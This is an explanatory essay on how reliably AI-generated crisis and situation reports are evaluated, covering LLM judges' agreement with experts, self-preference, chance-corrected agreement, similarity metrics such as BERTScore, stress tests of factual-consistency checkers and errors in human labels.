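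Lyu and colleagues also found that asking for dates helps a little. Their system has the model list the event, the people or organisations involved, the place, the date and the result before it summarises an article. When the date question was removed, Date F1 fell from 0.305 to 0.275 on crisis news and from 0.541 to 0.526 on Timeline17. This makes it more likely that a clearer prompt would raise the scores in OPOR-Bench, though probably not to a high level. The comparison is imperfect because news articles usually state the dates of events, whereas turning points in public attention have to be calculated.

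### A test that could settle the question

An easy first step would be to search the existing OPOR-Bench reports for phase dates. If most of the timelines contain none, the low score mainly reflects missing dates, and the prompt is the most likely cause. If they contain wrong dates, that is much stronger evidence of a failure of reasoning.

Researchers could then have each model write the timeline in three ways:

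1. with the original prompt
2. with a prompt that defines the phases and asks for all four dates
3. with the second prompt and a table of the number of posts per day

A large improvement from the first version to the second would mean the models had not known what to provide. If the scores rose only with the table, the main difficulty would be counting the posts, which an ordinary program can do. If the models still chose the wrong days when given the table, Yu and colleagues' explanation would be the most convincing.

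The researchers should score every version with exact matches and with tolerances of one and three days. They should also have new annotators date the same events, because a model can't be expected to match the students more closely than another trained person would.

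## Whether automatic checkers can be trusted

Researchers now use language models for most of the scoring in all three tests. An LLM judge may compare a report with a record, look for evidence for each claim, or identify which important facts the report contains. If the judge makes mistakes, a researcher may recommend the wrong model, and an aid agency may rely on a report with a false death toll.

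### Why researchers use them

The main reason to use automatic checkers is that they cost less than people. In Kumar's study, four language models acting as judges gave 16,016 usable verdicts, each on whether one report contained one kind of information. All the study's language model calls, including those that wrote the reports, cost $31.35, or about a fifth of a cent per verdict. Min and colleagues paid people about $4 to check one short biography.

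An automatic judge can also score everything again when a new model comes out. With 463 events, five models and two ways of writing, OPOR-Bench allows for 4,630 reports with 15 scores each, or 69,450 scores in total. Few research groups could pay experts to give that many.

LLM judges also agree with people fairly often. Decostanzi and colleagues report an F1 above 0.80 between human and LLM evaluations of their humanitarian reports. But a single figure can hide large differences between judges and between the things they judge.

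### How two judges compared with experts

Yu and colleagues had three experts score 500 OPOR-Bench reports on 50 events, after practising on 50 other reports. Two AI judges, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, scored the same reports. The table shows averages of the published figures. It gives the experts' agreement with each other as an intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement, and the judges' agreement with the experts as Spearman's correlation.

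| Scores | Experts with each other | GPT-4o with experts | DeepSeek-V3 with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title, summary and phase dates (7 scores) | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Main developments in the timeline (1) | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Opinion section (3) | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Suggestions (4) | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.09 |

Over all 15 scores, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.69. It did best where the experts also agreed with each other, and worst on advice, which has no right answer. DeepSeek-V3 received the same instructions and did much worse. Its correlation on the phase dates was only 0.18, although it was given the correct dates. These results support using GPT-4o to judge these reports, but not LLM judges in general.

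The experts had also written the scoring criteria, and a relief coordinator who read the same reports might have scored them differently. The comparison also can't reveal errors in the records if the experts and GPT-4o both relied on them. If a record gave 21 deaths for a flood that killed 12, the experts and GPT-4o would agree in wrongly marking down a report that gave the correct figure.

### The right order but the wrong level

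Spearman's correlation compares only the order of the reports, so a judge that scored every report one point higher than the experts did would still have a perfect correlation. Yu and colleagues therefore also measured how far the judge's scores were from the experts' on average. For GPT-4o, the difference was 0.53 points on the five-point scale.

GPT-4o gave the phase dates an average score of 1.25, which implies that the models got 6 percent of them right. Its scores differed from the experts' by 0.45 on average. If the 500 reports were typical, the experts' average could have been as high as 1.70, or 18 percent right. The models did badly by either count, but the exact figure is uncertain.

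DeepSeek-V3 also scored the reports higher than GPT-4o did, with an average of 4.02 against 3.62 for the same reports. That gap of 0.40 is about twice the 0.19 gap between the best and worst models in GPT-4o's scores. Comparing one model's score from GPT-4o with another model's score from DeepSeek-V3 would therefore mostly reflect the difference between the judges.

Even so, both judges put the five models in the same order, with Gemini 2.5 Pro first and Llama-3.3-70B last. Random errors partly cancel out when a judge scores hundreds of reports per model, so even a weak judge may rank models correctly. But when an agency wants to know whether a single report is right, there are no other scores to offset the judge's error.

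### Circularity and shared blind spots

An evaluation is circular if the judge shares the tendencies of the model it judges. The judge might give higher scores to reports in its own style, or accept an error because it would have made the same one. In OPOR-Bench, OpenAI models filled in the records, wrote a fifth of the reports and served as the main judge.

Yu and colleagues tested for self-preference by comparing the scores each judge gave its own reports with those it gave other reports. DeepSeek-V3 scored its own 0.03 points higher, and GPT-4o scored its own 0.02 points lower. The researchers conclude that the judges are highly objective. The comparison is not quite fair, because a model's own reports may be better or worse than the others.

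A better check is to compare the scores both judges gave the same two models. On the published averages, DeepSeek-V3 rated its own reports 0.06 points above GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o also rated DeepSeek-V3's reports above its own, by 0.02 points. These gaps differ by only 0.04 points, so self-preference seems to be small here.

It is harder to rule out that AI judges miss the kinds of errors they are prone to making themselves. Yu and colleagues warn of this possibility in the journal version of their paper, giving reasoning about time as an example. Their results are mixed. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were both bad at putting phase dates in their reports, but when judging those dates, GPT-4o agreed well with the experts and DeepSeek-V3 hardly at all.

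GPT-4o probably judged the dates better than it wrote them because the judge receives the four correct dates and only has to compare them. The judge is therefore most likely to make the same mistakes as the writer when it has to work out the answer itself, such as whether most users really blamed the council. GPT-4o's correlation of 0.80 with the experts on the opinion section is reassuring, but the experts may also have relied on a general impression of the posts instead of counting them.

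Kumar found a possible sign of circularity when comparing Gemini 3.7 Flash's ratings of the overall quality of the reports on Cyclone Idai with the completeness scores. The correlation was 0.25 when a Gemini model had also scored completeness and 0.17 when a model from another family had. The difference is too small to establish much, but it is in the direction one would expect if two scores from the same model agree partly because of that model's biases.

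### Agreement by chance

Kumar drew 100 items from the Idai reports to test the judges of completeness. Half came from professional reports and half from machine-written ones. Each item paired a report with one kind of information, such as casualties or funding. Kumar marked the information as present, partly present or absent without seeing the judges' answers.

| Judge | Items with a usable answer | Same answer as Kumar | Cohen's kappa |
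|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100 | 79.0% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99 | 82.8% | 0.62 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 90 | 85.6% | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100 | 91.0% | 0.80 |

The percentages flatter the judges, because Kumar marked 72 of the 100 items as present. A program that answered "present" every time would have been right 72 percent of the time without reading anything. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If p is the share of items on which two raters agree and e is the share on which they would agree by chance, then:

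κ = (p − e) ÷ (1 − e)

For Gemini 3.7 Flash, p is 0.91 and e is about 0.55, so kappa is 0.36 ÷ 0.45, or 0.80. The program that always answers "present" gets a kappa of 0.

Kumar planned to accept any judge whose agreement reached 0.7, but didn't specify whether this meant percentage agreement or kappa. All four judges pass on percentage agreement, but only Gemini 3.7 Flash passes on kappa. Only nine of the items were absent, so the sample provides little evidence of how well the judges recognise omissions, and detecting omissions is the main purpose of a completeness score.

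The judges were less reliable on machine-written reports than on professional ones. GPT-5.6 Luna's kappa fell from 0.76 on professional reports to 0.47 on machine reports, and Gemini's fell from 0.86 to 0.73. These figures are rough because there were only 50 items of each kind. Still, a researcher who tests a judge only on human writing could easily overestimate how well it will score machine reports. The drop in reliability weakens Kumar's results for Hurricanes Irma and Maria more than those for Idai, because GPT-5.6 Luna was an important check on the Irma and Maria results.

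Missing answers can also distort a comparison. Qwen3.8 Flash returned 159 unusable answers on the Idai reports. For the item on a report's own date and issuer, it returned unusable answers for 28 of 56 professional reports but only 3 of 102 machine reports. The answers were clearly not missing at random, so dropping them would not be reasonable.

All of this evidence comes from one disaster and one rater, who had also approved the list of 15 kinds of information. Another rater might have distinguished "present" from "partly present" differently.

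### Scores that measure similarity

An older kind of automatic score needs no judge and measures how closely a report resembles a reference report that a person wrote. ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE, finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even if other words come between them.

Suppose the reference for the flood is "Twelve people died after a dam gate failed". A report that reads "Seven people died after a dam gate failed" has the wrong death toll, but it scores 0.88 on ROUGE-L because it shares seven of its eight words with the reference. "A broken sluice at the dam killed 12" is correct but scores only 0.25.

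BERTScore was meant to handle such rewording. As *Beyond Imitation* (2026) explains, it represents each word as a list of numbers that reflects the word's meaning in context, and compares the two texts in that form. "Killed" can then count as close to "died". The score combines two averages:

P = average similarity of each word in the report to its best match in the reference

R = average similarity of each word in the reference to its best match in the report

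BERTScore = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

This solves the problem of the sluice but not that of the death toll, because "seven" and "twelve" are similar words in similar positions.

Kumar compared ROUGE-L and BERTScore with the completeness of the machine reports. ROUGE-L had no significant relationship with completeness for any of the three main disasters. BERTScore had a significant negative relationship with it, with correlations between -0.43 and -0.47, so more complete reports tended to score lower.

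Length partly explains why more complete reports had lower BERTScores. On Idai, longer reports were more complete (a correlation of 0.53) but had lower BERTScores (-0.45). A longer report may contain material on schools or funding that has no close match in the reference, which lowers precision (P). When Kumar controlled for length, the correlation between BERTScore and completeness weakened from -0.43 to -0.25.

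BERTScore's flaws may not fully explain the negative correlation, because the completeness scores came from LLM judges. If the judges gave long reports too much credit for mentioning a topic briefly, that would also produce a negative correlation. Kumar's test also doesn't show whether BERTScore detects unfaithful statements, since completeness and faithfulness are separate properties.

A general quality rating from a language model was no better. Gemini 3.7 Flash rated each report from 1 to 10 for usefulness, clarity, organisation and credibility. More complete reports tended to get higher ratings on Idai but lower ratings on Irma and Maria, and none of these relationships was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

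### How the LT4CPR competition ranked its entries

LT4CPR's 2026 competition still used similarity scores to rank systems that write situation reports. The guidelines described three measures: similarity to a reference report, a comparison of bullet points, and agreement on how confident each statement should be. But according to Kumar, the official results rank the systems by the average of BERTScore and BLEURT. BLEURT is a small language model trained on human ratings to predict how well a text matches a reference.

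The organisers give no reason for this choice in the call for entries or on their task page. When they first announced the task, LT4CPR's page listed "automatic + human evaluation", with details to follow. Cost and repeatability are plausible reasons, since anyone can run both scores for free and get the same result each time, whereas a commercial judge may change from one month to the next.

Kumar's results suggest that ranking systems by BERTScore could mislead. For each disaster, Kumar averaged the scores of each of the four combinations of model and prompt. On Idai and Irma, BERTScore ranked the four in the reverse order of their completeness. Four systems are too few for a firm conclusion, but if the same happened in a competition, the system with the least complete output would come first.

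The problem may be smaller in LT4CPR's competition. Its reference reports cite the tweets they draw on, so they should contain fewer facts that the systems could not have known. The entries also follow a fixed template, which may reduce differences in length. Kumar tested neither these references nor BLEURT. The organisers already calculate the comparison of bullet points, so publishing it next to the ranking would be an easy improvement.

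Another competition, on summaries of clinical cases, does something similar. Its leaderboard ranks systems by BERTScore but, according to *Metrics Explanation*, also has columns for faithfulness and completeness, scored by an LLM judge. Readers can at least see when a system's summaries closely resemble the references but contain unsupported statements.

### Specialised checkers on long documents

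Checking claims against the source documents doesn't require a reference report. Researchers have built small models that do this cheaply by estimating whether a passage supports a sentence. Most were designed for short texts. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) tested six of them on summaries of science fiction stories, human rights judgments and computer science papers.

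GPT-4o edited each summary in seven ways that should not have made it less faithful. For example, it paraphrased the summary, replaced words with synonyms, shortened it, or reworded a statement as an equivalent negative one ("the shelter is full" might become "the shelter has no space left"). A good checker should give the edited summary almost the same score as the original.

All six checkers changed their scores for at least some edits. UniEval had trouble with negations in all three fields. AlignScore's scores dropped sharply on legal summaries after paraphrasing, shortening or negation. MiniCheck was among the most stable, but it also had trouble with negations in legal texts.

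The scores also depended on how much text the checkers saw. For each sentence in a summary, a program retrieved the most similar sentences from the source. The checker compared the summary's sentence with each of them, and the best result counted. The researchers then repeated this, adding the two sentences before and the two sentences after each retrieved sentence. The table shows the original summaries' average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, without and with these added sentences.

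| Checker | Scientific papers | Science fiction | Legal judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.15, then 0.27 | 0.10, then 0.24 | 0.36, then 0.64 |
| MiniCheck | 0.17, then 0.15 | 0.11, then 0.19 | 0.47, then 0.60 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.22, then 0.25 | 0.22, then 0.24 | 0.33, then 0.34 |
| UniEval | 0.72, then 0.74 | 0.67, then 0.70 | 0.81, then 0.84 |

AlignScore's result for legal texts nearly doubled between the two conditions, even though the summaries were identical. Experts wrote the science fiction summaries, but three of these four checkers still scored them below 0.25. It is much more likely that the checkers failed to find or combine scattered evidence than that the experts made up most of what they wrote.

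Mujahid and colleagues also looked at general claims, which resemble many sentences in the source. Checkers usually gave these claims lower scores than specific ones on stories and judgments, but many gave them higher scores on the scientific papers, where each summary drew on several documents. The researchers suggest this may be because several documents repeated the same claim. Crisis coverage is also repetitive, so a checker might give a high score to an outdated death toll that many articles repeat.

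The study measures stability, not accuracy, so a useless checker that gave every summary 0.5 would pass the test. Nobody checked all the edits by hand, so some may have changed the meaning. A shortened summary might also deserve a slightly different score because it contains different sentences. The results are good evidence that one score from a small checker means little by itself, but they don't show whether a large LLM judge has the same weaknesses, because the study didn't include one.

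### Errors in the human labels

Of these studies, those that had human judgements treated them as the standard, and the others would have done the same. But people also miss errors. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, examined four collections of summaries in which each summary has one human label, faithful or unfaithful. By the usual definition, a summary is faithful only if every sentence is, but the researchers suspected that people call a summary faithful when most of it is.

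Five open models judged each sentence separately, and the results for each summary were combined in two ways. The strict score is the lowest score of any sentence, so one unfaithful sentence makes it 0. The lenient score is the average of the sentence scores. If two of three sentences are faithful, the strict score is 0 and the lenient score is 0.67.

If people applied the definition, their labels should correlate better with the strict score than with the lenient one. Instead, the labels correlated better with the lenient score for all five models on two of the four collections, and for three of the five models on the other two. With Qwen3-32B on the largest collection, the correlation was 0.47 for the lenient score and 0.39 for the strict one.

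Errors by the models that judge the sentences could also cause these gaps. If a model wrongly rejects a single sentence, the strict score falls to 0 while the average barely changes. To measure these errors, a person checked 492 sentences. The models' error rates ranged from about 10 to 29 percent, which the researchers calculate is low enough for their conclusion to hold.

They also looked for the errors directly. They took summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models rejected at least one sentence. A person then reviewed the rejected sentences in up to 25 of these summaries per collection.

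| Collection | Summaries | "Faithful" summaries in which all five models rejected a sentence | Rejected sentences that the reviewer found unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

In total, 61 of the 78 rejected sentences were unfaithful. If the sample from AggreFact-Other is typical, roughly 30 percent of the summaries labeled faithful in that collection contain an error. Some of the errors in these collections are trivial, such as leftover text from a website's menu, but others change a name, distort an event or attribute a statement to the wrong person.

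Researchers usually prefer the checker that agrees best with human labels. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a checker can rank first by being as lenient as the annotators. A stricter checker that finds real errors would lose points for each one the annotators missed.

The risk is probably greater for crisis reports, which are longer. The summaries in three of the four collections average between two and four sentences. If a report has 40 sentences and only the death toll is wrong, 97.5 percent of its sentences are correct, and a tired reader could well call it faithful. The experts in OPOR-Bench gave separate scores for aspects such as causes and impact, which should help. But the death toll is only part of the impact score, so an error in it may lower that score by just a point.

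### Safeguards

People who label reports should judge one claim at a time, as Decostanzi and colleagues' annotators did. A strict label for a whole report would catch more errors but contain little information. Even if each claim had a 98 percent chance of being right, only about 45 percent of reports with 40 independent claims would be free of errors. A list of the claims that failed is more useful than a single label or an average.

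Researchers should test the judge on the kind of text it will score. For crisis reports, the test set should contain machine-written reports with enough real errors and omissions to show whether the judge detects them. A sample of 100 items is affordable but imprecise. If a judge gets 91 of the 100 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 84 to 96 percent. Publishing kappa and the number of unusable answers for each judge would prevent the most obvious misreadings.

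Competitions can do this on a larger scale. In one RAG4Reports task, teams submitted automatic evaluators instead of reports. The organisers compared each evaluator's ranking of systems with a ranking based on human assessments. This tests whether an evaluator can choose between systems, but its judgments of individual reports still need a separate test.

Yu and colleagues propose testing judges on deliberately flawed reports. This is probably the best way to look for blind spots, because the researcher knows exactly where each error is and doesn't depend on annotators to find it. Combined with the harmless edits from the stress test, it would show both what a judge misses and what it wrongly rejects. For the flood, researchers could start with a correct report and make one change at a time:

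| Change to a correct report | What the judge should do |
|---|---|
| replace 12 deaths with 7 | lower the score for impact |
| add that the mayor resigned | reject the claim |
| delete the failed dam gate | lower the score for causes |
| move the peak of attention by a week | lower the score for phase dates |
| reword every sentence | change nothing |

An ordinary program can do some checks instead of a language model. Once a model has extracted the four phase dates from a report, the program can compare them with the correct dates and apply the same tolerance every time. It can also check death tolls this way if each figure has a label, which avoids the false matches in Kumar's comparison of figures. Yu and colleagues also recommend combining judges with specialised tools and human oversight.

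The judge should come from a different model family than the writer, and preferably from a different family than the model that filled in the records. A second judge is worth the small extra cost. If the two judges rank the systems differently, the ranking is not yet reliable. A person should check any claim they disagree about. Agreement is weaker evidence because both judges may have missed the same error, so someone should still open the sources for the few claims that could do serious harm, such as the number of deaths or whether a shelter has room.
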